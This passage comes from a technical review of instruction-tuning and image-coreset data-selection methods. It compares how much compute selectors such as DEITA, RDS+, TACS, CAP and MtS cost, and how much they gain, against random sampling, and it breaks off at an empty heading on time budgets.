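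On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 picks the better of two answers, only DEITA consistently beat random sampling. The ranking of the other selectors varied between settings. On Dolly, Cherry was the best selector at 5,000 examples and the worst at 10,000, so a developer who relied on a trial at the smaller size would have picked the worst selector for the larger one.

The ranking also depended on the benchmark. Random sampling did worst on MMLU but was competitive on an average of seven tasks that included MMLU. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognize the answer that follows an instruction, training on the whole pool beat both selected and random subsets.

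The scores carried some information. Diddee and Ippolito also sampled at random from the examples that no selector had ranked among its top 10,000, and in most settings these examples produced worse models than any selector's choices did. Their ordinary random baseline was slightly handicapped because they redrew any random subset that shared more than 30% of its examples with a selector's choice, or about 50% for 10,000 examples from Dolly. Two random subsets of 10,000 from Dolly's 15,000 examples would share about 67%.

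### What scoring cost in dollars

Diddee and Ippolito timed each selector on a machine with eight A6000 GPUs, rented for about $8 an hour. For Alpagasus, they used OpenAI's fee as the cost.

| Pool | Alpagasus (API fee) | Cherry | DEITA | Training on the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, 15,000 | $3.70 | $32.07 | $9.98 | $5.20 |
| Alpaca, 52,000 | $12.66 | $111.15 | $33.80 | $15.60 |
| FLAN, 88,000 | $21.46 | $188.20 | $57.20 | $28.60 |
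| Evol, about 200,000 | $50.00 | $427.00 | $130.00 | $216.00 |

On Alpaca, scoring with Cherry took seven times as much compute as training on every example, and scoring with DEITA took twice as much. Choosing the longest answers took almost no compute.

According to the caption of the original table, three of the four selectors can cost more than full training. The figures support this for only two, Cherry in every row and DEITA in three. The Alpagasus fee is below the cost of full training in all four rows. Diddee and Ippolito kept both the table and the caption in the version they published in 2025.

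Their discussion of costs argues instead that a developer who doesn't know which selector will work has to try several, so the relevant cost is the sum of a row. For Alpaca that sum is $157.61, ten times the cost of full training. This is a fair point about choosing between selectors, but it doesn't make Alpagasus alone more expensive than full training.

The caption is closer to correct if the cost includes training on the selected examples. Training on 10,000 of the 52,000 Alpaca examples would cost about $3.00, which brings the Alpagasus total to $15.66, six cents more than full training. The total would be $7.17 on Dolly, compared with $5.20 for full training, but it would still be well below the cost of full training on FLAN and Evol.

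### Why neither rent nor an API fee measures compute

Cherry looks much worse when compared by rental price than by FLOPs. Computing an IFD score takes one forward pass over the request and answer and another over the answer alone, for a total of at most 4N FLOPs per token for a model with N parameters. The clustering step adds at most 2N. Three epochs of training take 18N, so Cherry should need at most a third of the compute of full training, yet it took seven times as long.

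Slow software is the likely explanation. Diddee and Ippolito report that DEITA's scorer originally took 120 minutes per 1,000 examples, but took 2 minutes with vLLM, a program that runs language models efficiently. Without vLLM, DEITA would have cost about $830 on Alpaca instead of $33.80. Better code might also speed up Cherry's loss computation, which took 15 minutes per 1,000 examples.

The scoring times are also extrapolations. Cherry is listed at 16.45 minutes per 1,000 examples for every pool, and DEITA at 5. Training times vary from 2.3 minutes per 1,000 examples on Alpaca to 8.1 on Evol, presumably because Evol's examples are longer. Longer examples would also take longer to score, so DEITA's apparent saving on Evol may be partly an artefact of the extrapolation.

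An API fee is an even worse measure of compute. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-3.5, so outsiders cannot convert the fee into FLOPs. The fee may include a profit or a subsidy, and it can change while the computation stays the same. A provider can also fill its machines with requests from many customers, which a developer with one rented machine cannot do. By the earlier estimate for short verdicts, a judge ten times the size of the trained model would need about twice the compute of a three-epoch run on the whole pool, but the API fee for scoring Alpaca in Alpagasus was only 81% of the price of such a run.

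Measuring the budget in dollars still makes sense for a developer who has to pay the bill. Such a comparison should give the random baseline the same dollar budget and report the prices and software that the cost figures depend on.

Extra money would not always have helped the random baseline in Diddee and Ippolito's study. Selected and random subsets both often beat the whole pool, although the researchers had not tuned the full training runs. If more random data brings no improvement, a compute-matched comparison gives the same result as a data-matched one. But training on a small random subset is then a very cheap alternative to selection.

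### Significance tests on larger pools

*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the one behind LESS) tested six selectors that need no outside judge, on pools of about 440,000 and over 1 million examples. It compared each selector's choice of 10,000 examples with five random samples of the same size, using a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one set of numbers tends to be higher than another. None of the 24 p-values was close to significant, the lowest being 0.30, even before counting the compute used for scoring.

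The test was weak. It appears to pool scores from all the benchmarks, so large differences between benchmarks hide small differences between selectors. A recalculation from the published scores for Llama 3 8B on the larger data pool, OpenHermes, suggests that even a selector two points above the random average on every benchmark would get a p-value of about 0.2.

The average scores are better evidence. With Llama 3 8B on OpenHermes, the five random samples averaged between 51.6 and 54.0 points, while the six selectors averaged between 47.6 and 53.5. Some selectors were also very slow. DiverseEvol, which looks for examples unlike those already chosen, took five to seven days on eight A100 GPUs.

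Xia, Yu and colleagues recommend a simpler method, which groups the pool into clusters and chooses examples by length within each. On OpenHermes this raised Llama 3 8B to 56.2 points, about three above the random average, but it made almost no difference for Qwen2 7B. Measuring length takes almost no compute, but longer examples take more compute to train on. Two sets of 10,000 examples can therefore differ a lot in training compute, and part of the three-point gain may come from the extra tokens.

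### How RDS+ works

Ivison and colleagues tested nine approaches on the data considered for Tülu 2, an open instruction-tuned model. They drew a pool of 200,000 examples from the full 5.8 million. After fine-tuning Llama 2 7B for two epochs, they measured performance on seven tasks: MMLU, BBH, TydiQA, GSM8k (school mathematics), HumanEval (programming), SQuAD (reading comprehension) and AlpacaEval.

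Their best selector, RDS+, compares the pool with a small query set of examples that resemble the target task. The query set had 8 examples for GSM8k, 9 for TydiQA and up to 500 for the other tasks.

1. The developer runs the model that will later be trained over every example in the pool, and takes the vector that its last layer produces for each token.
2. A weighted average turns these vectors into one vector per example. In an example of L tokens, token i gets the weight i / (1 + 2 + … + L), so in a three-token example the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Later tokens count for more because the model has seen more of the text by the time it reaches them.
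3. The developer does the same for the query examples and computes the cosine similarity between each of them and each example in the pool.
4. The query examples take turns. Each one adds the most similar example that is still available, until the subset is full.

The turns in step 4 prevent a few query examples from filling the whole subset. When one model has to serve several tasks, selection alternates between them in the same way. Ivison and colleagues also tried averaging the similarities across tasks, which lowered the final score from 50.9 to 47.9. Similarities were consistently higher for GSM8k than for AlpacaEval, so the averages favoured mathematics data.

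The weighting in step 2 matters less. A plain average of the token vectors scored 45.8 in the small pool, compared with 46.4 for the weighted average. Using only the requests reduced the score to 43.2.

### RDS+ at equal dataset size

In the first experiment, Ivison and colleagues selected 10,000 examples separately for each task and trained one model per task. The table gives averages over the seven tasks. Balanced random sampling draws equally from each source dataset, while uniform sampling draws examples without regard to source.

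| Selector | From 200,000 examples | From 5.8 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run |
| NV-Embed-v2, a large embedding model | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Balanced random | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| GTR-base, a small embedding model | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Uniform random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |

RDS+ led balanced random sampling by 4.2 points in the small pool and 9.4 in the large one. IFD, the score Cherry uses, did worse than random sampling in both pools. The random-sampling figures are averages of three runs and the others come from single runs, so gaps of a point or less mean little.

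The larger pool helped RDS+ because the best 10,000 of 5.8 million examples can match the target more closely than the best 10,000 of 200,000. Most of the improvement came from GSM8k, which rose from 20.9 to 33.9, and AlpacaEval, which rose from 42.3 to 53.5. MMLU, BBH, HumanEval and SQuAD each gained less than a point.

### RDS+ at equal compute

The second experiment trained a single model for all seven tasks, on subsets of up to 2.5 million examples. RDS+ beat balanced random sampling at every dataset size. When Ivison and colleagues plotted accuracy against the total compute for selection and training, RDS+ became the better choice at about 326,000 selected examples. From that size on, they reported, it scored two points higher on average than random sampling while using less compute.

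If all examples have the same length, scoring six of them takes as much compute as training on one for two epochs (2N versus 12N FLOPs per token). Scoring 5.8 million examples therefore takes as much compute as training on about 0.97 million more random ones.

This scoring takes the same compute however many examples the developer keeps. If the developer selects 10,000 examples, the compute-matched random sample has 980,000 (98 times as many). For 326,000 selected examples, it has 1.3 million (four times as many), and for 2.5 million, it has 1.4 times as many.

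Additional random data also helps less as the dataset grows. Going from 10,000 to 326,000 balanced random examples raised the average from 41.1 to 47.5, or 1.3 points per doubling. Going from there to the whole pool added about 3.3 points, or 0.8 per doubling. The random baseline therefore gains most at the small end, where it gets almost a hundred times more data and each doubling still brings a large improvement. At the large end it gets only a little more data, which hardly raises the average.

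These figures allow a rough check of the claimed lead. If accuracy rises evenly with each doubling of the training set, a model trained on 1.3 million random examples would score about 49.1. With the same compute, RDS+ scored 50.9 using 326,000 selected examples, 1.8 points higher. Training on the whole pool gave nearly the same score as RDS+ but needed about four and a half times the compute.

In the paper's chart, Ivison and colleagues counted the forward pass twice, so scoring was equivalent to 1.94 million random examples instead of the 0.97 million in this arithmetic. Counting it once would move the break-even point below 326,000.

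Their running times give some support to the FLOP estimate. Scoring the 4.8 million examples of a second pool took 87 hours of H100 processor time. Judging by their training times, that would have been enough to train on between 440,000 and 1.7 million examples. The calculation from FLOPs gives 800,000.

### Which tasks gain from selection

Results differ greatly between tasks, which the average doesn't show. The table below gives compute in units of training on one random example for two epochs. The middle column gives the results of seven specialized models, but its compute figure is for one of them and includes all the compute used for scoring.

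| Task | Balanced random, 326,000 | RDS+, 10,000 per task | RDS+, 326,000 for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0.33 million | 0.98 million | 1.30 million |
| MMLU | 51.5 | 47.5 | 50.2 |
| BBH | 45.1 | 42.9 | 44.7 |
| TydiQA | 50.7 | 54.9 | 56.3 |
| GSM8k | 21.8 | 33.9 | 35.2 |
| HumanEval | 32.2 | 32.4 | 35.1 |
| SQuAD | 87.9 | 88.5 | 89.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 43.2 | 53.5 | 45.6 |
| Average | 47.5 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

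On MMLU and BBH, random sampling beat RDS+ even at equal dataset size, while using a quarter of the compute. These are two of Yin and Rush's three benchmarks, so the two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. GSM8k accounts for more than half of RDS+'s average lead at 326,000 examples. Without it, the lead would fall from 3.4 points to 1.7 at equal dataset size, and would be smaller still at equal compute.

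The middle column also limits the rule that RDS+ is worth its compute only for large selections, which applies to training one model for many tasks. For a developer who wants only a mathematics model, training on 10,000 selected examples gave a score 12 points higher than training on 326,000 random ones. Scoring the pool tripled the compute, but random selection would catch up only if tripling its data added 12 points, and the whole experiment gives little reason to expect that. The developer could also store the pool's vectors and reuse them for other tasks, processing only the new query set each time.

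Smaller scoring models further reduce the compute needed for scoring. GTR-base, the embedding model in the earlier table, has about 1.6% of the parameters of Llama 2 7B, so running it over 5.8 million examples takes as much compute as training on about 16,000 random ones. With 10,000 examples per task, selection with GTR-base averaged 5.3 points more than balanced random sampling. A separate test compared eight scoring models for RDS+, averaging results over eight trained models. A 1.5-billion-parameter scorer reached 61.9 points and Llama 2 7B reached 63.0. The 70-billion-parameter models did no better than Llama 2 7B.

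### Why the studies disagree

The lack of a specific target task explains much of why these selectors lose to random sampling. Alpagasus, Cherry and DEITA rank the same examples highest whether the model will be tested on mathematics or on conversation. Ivison and colleagues also found that selectors of this kind lost to random sampling. Xia, Yu and colleagues tested LESS, which needs a target, but they used 1,000 random examples from the pool as the target set. LESS was therefore selecting for resemblance to the pool, which random sampling already provides.

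RDS+ lost most of its advantage when the query set did not match the tests. It scored 47.8 with queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, against 47.5 for balanced random sampling. It scored 50.4 with queries from Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, and Ivison and colleagues conclude that a good query set can make up for not knowing the test tasks. Their results on a second pool, for the later Tülu 3 model, make that doubtful, because the Arena Hard queries led to an average of 67.3, seven points below random sampling, while queries from the test tasks led to 76.1.

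The composition of the pool also matters. Open Orca makes up 71% of the 5.8 million examples and the programming dataset Code Alpaca only 0.3%, so a uniform random sample consists mostly of one kind of data. Balanced sampling corrects this without any scoring. At 326,000 examples, it scored three points higher than uniform sampling, which is nearly half of RDS+'s lead over uniform sampling. In a pool with a single source, such as Alpaca or Dolly, a selector has much less irrelevant material to remove.

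A large pool is not enough without a known target. Xia, Yu and colleagues used pools of up to a million examples from many sources and found no reliable gain. When a selector does work, a larger pool gives it better examples to choose from but takes more compute to score. Enlarging the pool from 200,000 to 5.8 million examples improved RDS+ by another 4.1 points and took 29 times the scoring compute.

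The number of epochs is probably the least important difference. Scoring the large pool would cost as much as training on 1.94 million random examples for one epoch, or 0.65 million for three. Diddee and Ippolito trained for three epochs, which favours selection, and still found random sampling competitive.

### Later tests of RDS+ and difficulty scores

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) found weaker results for RDS+ in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*. They selected between 500 and 10,000 examples from a subsample of the Tülu 2 pool and trained Llama 2 7B on them. RDS+ was the best method only on GSM8k. LESS did better on BBH, TydiQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and RDS+ was about level with random sampling on programming. Random sampling often caught up as the number of examples grew. With the Dolci Instruct pool, RDS+ matched or beat LESS. These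 comparisons use equal amounts of training data, so they don't count the extra compute LESS needs for scoring.

Nayak and colleagues also checked whether similarity to the query set predicts usefulness. They sorted the pool into ten groups by similarity and trained a model on 500 examples from each. When they measured similarity with RDS+ vectors, the closest groups did not reliably give the lowest loss on the queries, and on BBH the most distant group gave the lowest loss. With LESS gradients, closer groups consistently gave a lower loss, though not always a better test score.

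*On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) compares methods for selecting from a pool of 2 million examples. Its results for RDS+ imply an average score about 0.7 points below training on the whole pool when the method kept 70,000 examples, and 0.9 points below when it kept 100,000. A new method that compresses the model's vectors before comparing them did slightly better than training on the whole pool. Both methods used at most 5% of the data for training, but they had to run a model over all 2 million examples.

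The evidence against difficulty scores has been more consistent. *Rethinking Data Selection*, a different paper from the one by Xia, Yu and colleagues, reports tests on Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Selectors that favour difficult examples always did worse than random sampling on tasks where the model writes out an answer. Choosing examples from across the pool's clusters matched or beat random sampling. The paper's explanation is that difficult examples cover too little of the range of requests a model will receive.

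## Recent selectors that report their own cost

Four papers from 2026 introduce selectors and report how much compute selection uses or saves. In their main comparisons, random sampling gets the same amount of training data as the selector, with no extra training to make up for the compute spent on scoring. Rough estimates from their figures suggest that if total compute were equal, selection would probably beat random sampling on multilingual question answering and school mathematics, and probably lose on programming.

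### Selection hours without training hours

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Target Select for Itself*, present TACS as an alternative to LESS that needs less compute. They start from a weakness in LESS, which is that its rankings depend on its warm-up data. When they changed only that data, two runs shared between 7% and 67% of their top 500 examples. Models trained on the resulting subsets scored between 57.4 and 62.6 on TyDiQA.

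TACS warms up on the target examples instead of the pool.

1. The developer fine-tunes the model with a very small LoRA on the target examples (285 for MMLU, 81 for BBH and 9 for TyDiQA) and saves checkpoints along the way.
2. The developer measures the loss on every pool example at the first checkpoint and at the last one.
3. The score is the relative drop in loss:

score(z) = (first loss on z − last loss on z) / first loss on z

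The score is the drop in an example's loss divided by its starting loss, so a fall from 2.0 to 1.9 scores 0.05 and a fall from 0.5 to 0.4 scores 0.2. The reasoning is that if an example gets easier as the model learns the task, it probably exercises the same skill. Scoring the pool takes two forward passes per example and no gradients.

Yang and colleagues measured selection time in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). They used Llama 3.2 3B, four pools totaling 271,000 examples, and three target tasks. The table also includes ToV, which measures how a small training step on the target examples changes the loss on each pool example. In the formulas, m is the number of pools and k is the number of targets.

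| Selector | GPU-hours | Four pools, three targets |
|---|---|---|
| LESS | 46.38m + 0.15mk | 187 |
| ToV | 1.06m + 10.04mk | 125 |
| TACS | 2.64k + 4.21mk | 58 |

LESS spends nearly all of its time computing gradients for the pool, which it can reuse for new targets, whereas TACS has to process the pool again for each one. Yang and colleagues write that LESS takes less compute than TACS with an "exceptionally large number" of targets, but their own formulas put the crossover at seven targets for one pool and ten for four pools. Yin and Rush calculated that LESS needs 5 to 20 tasks to justify its compute, so many developers with enough tasks for LESS would save little or no compute by switching to TACS.

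These figures exclude the final training runs, for which Yang and colleagues give no hours. The ToV warm-up gives a rough estimate, because it trains on a random 5% of a pool for four epochs and the final runs train on a selected 5% for the same number. It takes 1.06 GPU-hours per pool. Across the experiment's twelve combinations of pool and target, TACS takes an average of 4.9 GPU-hours to choose data for a training run of about 1.1 GPU-hours. The same total compute would be enough to train on a random sample of about 28% of the pool instead of 5%. The total for LESS would be enough for about 79%.

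| Task | No fine-tuning | Random 5% | LESS 5% | TACS 5% | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 56.2 | 55.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 | 54.4 |
| TyDiQA | 42.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 60.9 | 52.0 |
| BBH | 48.6 | 47.4 | 47.6 | 47.9 | 47.3 |

These scores are averages over the four pools. On TyDiQA, TACS beats both the random 5% and the whole pool by about nine points or more, so a random 28% would probably not match it. On MMLU and BBH, the model scored slightly higher without fine-tuning, so money spent on selecting data for them would be wasted.

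The TyDiQA result also depends on the pool. With Flan V2, a random 5% scored 57.5, TACS 59.3, and the whole pool 62.4. Random sampling with the larger budget might well match TACS there.

### Whether needing fewer examples pays for the scoring

A selector that reaches a given accuracy with fewer examples saves training time, but scoring the data may take longer than the time saved. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay*, argue that their selector, CAP, saves more time than its scoring takes. On GSM8k, random sampling needed 8,000 examples to reach an accuracy of 69.4. CAP reached 67.8 with 2,000 examples and 74.3 with 4,000, so by interpolation it needed about 2,500 to match random sampling.

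CAP aims to select examples containing information that the model cannot yet produce on its own. For each request in the pool, the model writes an answer of up to 48 tokens. The developer then runs the model on the request twice, once with the first 48 tokens of the reference answer appended and once with the model's own answer appended. At each layer, the difference between the two runs is one minus the cosine similarity of their internal vectors.

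Wang and colleagues expect differences in the first third of the layers to reflect wording and format, and those in the last third to reflect knowledge as well. They therefore fit a line that predicts the late difference from the early one over the whole pool. The score is what the line fails to predict:

CAP = late difference − (α + β × early difference)

This helps because difficulty scores can rank junk highly. When Wang and colleagues mixed random junk into a pool, a perplexity score ranked the junk above all the clean examples, while CAP ranked it below 99.7% of them.

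Scoring the 80,000 mathematics examples took about 63 minutes on four A100 processors, or 4.2 GPU-hours. Wang and colleagues multiply such figures by the average share of time the processors were busy, which gives 2.8 GPU-hours, both for mathematics and on average across their three subjects. By this measure, CAP uses 11% less GPU time than LESS. Without this adjustment, both methods took about 4.3 GPU-hours on average, so a developer who rents the machines would save nothing by choosing CAP.

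CAP saves 5,500 training examples on GSM8k (8,000 minus 2,500). To offset 2.8 GPU-hours of scoring, training would have to take at least 1.8 GPU-seconds per example, or 2.8 GPU-seconds if idle time counts. Wang and colleagues report no training times, but the 6N rule gives an estimate. Their model, Marin 8B, has about 8 billion parameters, and they used a memory-saving setting that repeats the forward pass, which raises 6N to about 8N. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion FLOPs per second. At 40% of that speed, training on a 500-token example takes about a quarter of a second. Training on 5,500 fewer examples therefore saves 0.4 GPU-hours, about a seventh of the scoring time.

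Counting FLOPs leads to the same conclusion without any assumption about speed. If a typical problem has 100 tokens, the generation and the two forward passes process 444 tokens per example, which takes 888N FLOPs. Over 80,000 examples, that equals ordinary training, at 6N FLOPs per token, on 5,500 examples of about 2,150 tokens each. Wang and colleagues cut off training examples at 2,048 tokens, and most were much shorter. For a single training run, scoring therefore takes more compute than it saves, and a developer who only wants 69.4 on GSM8k should use random data.

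The comparison looks better for CAP if the developer wants the highest accuracy:

| Test | Random 8,000 | CAP 8,000 | Whole pool (80,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 69.4 | 76.0 | 72.5 |
| HumanEval | 30.5 | 35.4 | 43.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, science subjects | 38.2 | 39.1 | 39.8 |

At a quarter of a second of training per example, the time spent scoring the mathematics data would be enough to train on about 39,000 more random examples, or 59,000 if idle time counts. A random sample using the same compute would then have roughly 47,000 to 67,000 examples, still less than the whole pool. Even a model trained on the whole pool scored 3.5 points below CAP on GSM8k, so selection would probably still score higher at equal compute. This is not certain, because each score comes from one training run and has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

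Programming gives the opposite result. In an additional test, training on 20,000 random examples gave a HumanEval score of 34.8, close to the 35.4 that CAP reached with 8,000. If training takes less than about 0.8 GPU-seconds per example, the 12,000 extra examples use less compute than the scoring. A random sample that matched CAP's total compute would then be even larger, and training on the whole pool scored eight points above CAP. On the science questions, the differences are too small to favour either method.

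### Calibration shared among five training runs

The selector Mixture-then-Select (MtS) mainly decides how much of each kind of data to use. In *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples*, Zhang, Wang and Li (2026) divide a pool of 50,000 instruction examples into eight domains, such as mathematics, programming and dialogue. They argue that scoring examples separately misses the effect of combining them. If one example improves the model by 2 units and another by 3, but both together improve it by 7, the pair has an interaction of 2.

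MtS begins with a calibration step, in which the developer trains the model on trial subsets, measures the results, and fits a predictor of how useful a given mixture of domains will be. This step also produces a value for each example. MtS then picks the mixture with the highest predicted usefulness and fills each domain's quota with its highest-valued examples.

The cost table for MtS gives totals for selection and training combined, unlike the TACS and CAP figures. It covers Qwen3 8B and measures utility as the reduction in loss on held-out examples, so higher is better. "Stratified" ranks examples by the same values as MtS and takes the same number from every domain.

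| Method | Training examples | Utility | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified | 1,000 | 0.666 | 0.58 |
| Stratified | 5,000 | 0.678 | 2.92 |
| MtS | 1,000 | 0.694 | 16.58 |
| Whole pool | 50,000 | 0.548 | 29.17 |
| LESS | 1,000 | 0.548 | 70.58 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that MtS uses 43% less compute than training on the whole pool, even with calibration counted in full. But every total includes five training runs with different random seeds. Researchers need several seeds to measure noise, but a developer usually wants one model.

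According to the table, one run on 1,000 examples takes 0.12 GPU-hours, one run on the whole pool takes 5.8, and calibration takes 16.0. MtS therefore takes 16.1 GPU-hours for a single model, almost three times as many as training on the whole pool. Runs on the same pool and base model can share the calibration, so from the third run onward MtS takes less compute in total than training on the whole pool each time. Zhang and colleagues report that the mixture, though not the ranking of examples, also carries over to other models.

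Another problem is that the low totals for Stratified include only training time, although its ranking uses values from calibration. Zhang and colleagues say that MtS keeps its lead when calibration is counted for such baselines too. This is a fair comparison between two ways of using the values, but the table gives no utility for a Stratified selection that takes 0.58 GPU-hours with calibration included.

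Scores that take less compute are a possible substitute. Zhang and colleagues tried EL2N, which measures the size of the model's prediction errors, and write that MtS with EL2N keeps 97% of the utility. But the figures in their results table work out to 86% for the pool of 50,000 examples (0.597 against 0.694) and 94% for the pool of 200,000 (0.677 against 0.718).

The cost table omits random sampling, but elsewhere the paper reports a utility of 0.549 for 1,000 random examples, almost the same as for the whole pool. More random data apparently doesn't help in this setting, so MtS would probably keep its lead in a compute-matched comparison. But a developer satisfied with a utility of 0.55 can get it from 1,000 random examples with 0.12 GPU-hours.

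Lower loss also does not guarantee better answers. MtS has a modest lead over LESS on some benchmarks, such as GSM8k (80.6 against 79.3), and Zhang and colleagues chose the best MtS setting separately for each benchmark.

### Counting training tokens instead of compute

Continued pretraining teaches an existing model a new field by training it on large amounts of text, which can make it forget what it already knew. In *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) select medical text to limit this forgetting.

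Their selector computes the gradient of each document for the LoRA weights. It also uses the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the model's predictions depend on each weight, which they estimate by averaging squared gradients over general text. The selector makes two versions of each document's gradient. One version, a, multiplies each entry by the square root of that weight's Fisher information, which emphasizes the weights that matter for existing abilities. The other, b, divides by it, which emphasizes weights the model depends on less. The value of a set S of documents is

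f(S) = log det(I + β × sum of aaᵀ) + α × log det(I + γ × sum of bbᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix and α, β and γ are constants. The determinant is large when the gradients are large and point in many different directions, so a near-copy of a chosen document adds little. Documents pass through the selector once, and it keeps those that raise f by enough.

Removing the first term raised the average loss on general tests from 0.4 points to 5.0. It isn't obvious why this term should prevent forgetting, since it rewards documents with large gradients on important weights.

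Zhao and colleagues' main efficiency claim is that the selector has a tenfold advantage in token efficiency over replay, which mixes general text into the training data to reduce forgetting. TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, had better results with 1 billion selected tokens than with 10 billion tokens using replay.

The advantage must be smaller when measured in compute, because scoring a document takes a gradient, which adds between two-thirds and all of the compute of training on it. Even if the selector kept every document it scored, the advantage would fall to five- or sixfold, and each rejected document reduces it further. The selector would have used as much compute as replay after scoring roughly 9 to 14 billion tokens, and the medical corpus contains 45 billion.

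Zhao and colleagues also time the selection rule at 1.2 milliseconds, compared with 0.3 for ranking documents by gradient size. These times cannot include computing the gradient, which would take more than 25 milliseconds for a 2,048-token document even at an A100's maximum speed.

Replay is also easy to beat on medical questions. The table shows the average change on medical tests and the average points lost on general tests.

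| Method | Training tokens | Medical gain | General loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector | 1 billion | +3.0 | 0.6 |
| Selector | 4 billion | +5.5 | 0.4 |
| Replay | 4 billion | −2.6 | 0.9 |
| Replay | 10 billion | −2.0 | 0.8 |
| Random medical text | 4 billion | +0.2 | 3.5 |

With replay, the model answered medical questions worse than it had before training, at every budget from 1 to 10 billion tokens. Random medical text is a more informative baseline, and the selector beats it by a wide margin when both use the same amount of data. If random selection were given the same total compute, including the compute used for scoring, it could train on at least several billion more tokens. These might raise its medical score, but they would probably not undo the forgetting.

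### Reporting a cost and matching it

Needing less compute than LESS is weak evidence that a selector is efficient, because researchers run LESS in very different ways. The published times for scoring 1,000 examples with LESS are about 0.05 GPU-hours in the CAP paper, 0.7 in the TACS paper and 1.4 in the MtS paper. The CAP and MtS times differ by a factor of 26, although both papers used models with about 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues skipped the warm-up and computed one gradient per example, while Yang and colleagues used four checkpoints. Hardware and software may account for some of the remaining difference.

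The budget in CADS, the method introduced in *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection*, leaves out the cost of selection altogether.

The table compares the four new selectors with the two earlier studies that counted scoring against random sampling as well.

| Study | Published selection cost | Added to training? | What random sampling received |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACS | 58 GPU-hours for 12 selections | No | Same number of examples |
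| CAP | 2.8 GPU-hours per pool | No | Same number of examples |
| MtS | 16 GPU-hours for calibration | Yes, over five runs | Same number of examples |
| Fisher-guided selector | 1.2 milliseconds for the selection rule | Not in the tenfold claim | Same number of tokens |
| Yin and Rush | FLOPs for each selector | Yes | Equal compute, up to one epoch |
| Ivison and colleagues | FLOPs for each selector | Yes | Equal compute, up to the whole pool |

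## Image classification: a 2026 audit that times selection and training together

Image classifiers can be small enough to train from scratch hundreds of times, so researchers can test many selectors at many budgets. *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared eleven methods for selecting a coreset, a subset chosen to stand in for the whole dataset, over 1,674 training runs and counted selection and training time together. On each of two datasets, either random sampling or training on the full dataset won at all eight time budgets tested.

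Selection time explains only part of this result. In these experiments, a few passes over all the images also produced a much better model than many passes over a small subset, even a well-chosen one.

### How Herding, EL2N and Forgetting choose images

Herding is designed to select a subset that resembles the whole pool. The developer trains a scoring model on the pool, runs it over every image, and records the model's last-layer vector for each image. Within each class, Herding then picks images one at a time so that the average vector of the picked images stays close to the class average. Suppose the class averages 5 on some feature and the first picked image has a value of 6. The next pick would be an image with a value near 4, which brings the average of the picked images back to about 5.

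Herding chooses each example to correct for the earlier picks, so it matches the pool's averages with fewer examples than random sampling needs. The 2016 review *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* gives the error after T picks as proportional to 1/T, compared with 1/√T for random draws. This result concerns averages and doesn't guarantee that a model trained on the subset will be more accurate.

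EL2N looks for difficult images. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, define it as the size of the model's error early in training:

EL2N(x, y) = average over training runs of ‖p(x) − y‖

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities the model gives to the classes, and y is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give a score of 0.37, while 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 give 1.07. The selector keeps the images with the highest scores. A single run gives less useful scores, so Paul and colleagues averaged the scores over ten runs, which makes scoring take ten times as much compute.

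Forgetting also favors difficult images, but it measures difficulty over a longer stretch of training. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) counts how often the model classifies an image correctly and then gets it wrong the next time it comes up. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the model never forgot 31% of the images once it had learned them, and the selector drops these first.

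Liu and Han also tested GraNd, which ranks images by the size of their gradients, and five other selectors. The remaining two methods were plain random sampling and class-balanced random sampling, which draws the same share from every class.

### Accuracy at equal subset size

The study used four main datasets and trained ResNet-18, a network with about 12 million parameters, from scratch on each.

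| Dataset | Training images | Classes | Accuracy with all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 | 95.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 | 200 | 66.7% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 5,994 | 200 | 49.2% |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,281,167 | 1,000 | 67.8% |

When selection time is not counted, Herding does well on small subsets. On Tiny ImageNet, it beat every other method by more than three points at 5% and 10% of the data. Forgetting was often the best method when the subset was at least half of the pool, but most methods performed similarly at those sizes.

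EL2N did much worse than random sampling on small subsets. A model trained on the 5% of CIFAR-10 that EL2N selected reached 15% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. The worst of 30 random subsets gave 55.5%. Liu and Han had scored the images after one epoch, earlier than Paul and colleagues did, so they repeated the test with scores from epoch 20. Accuracy rose to 32%, still 30 points below random sampling.

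Paul and colleagues had already seen accuracy drop sharply at extreme pruning, and suggested that keeping only the hardest images leaves out whole groups that appear in the test data. Measurements on ImageNet fit this explanation. About 48% of the images that EL2N kept were among the 20% farthest from the center of their class, so the model was trained on few typical examples.

Liu and Han also timed six of the selectors on three datasets at three subset sizes, for a total of 54 combinations. Every one took longer than random sampling at the same subset size. Accuracy was also lower in 34 of them, and it was more than one point higher in only nine.

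### How the time budgets work

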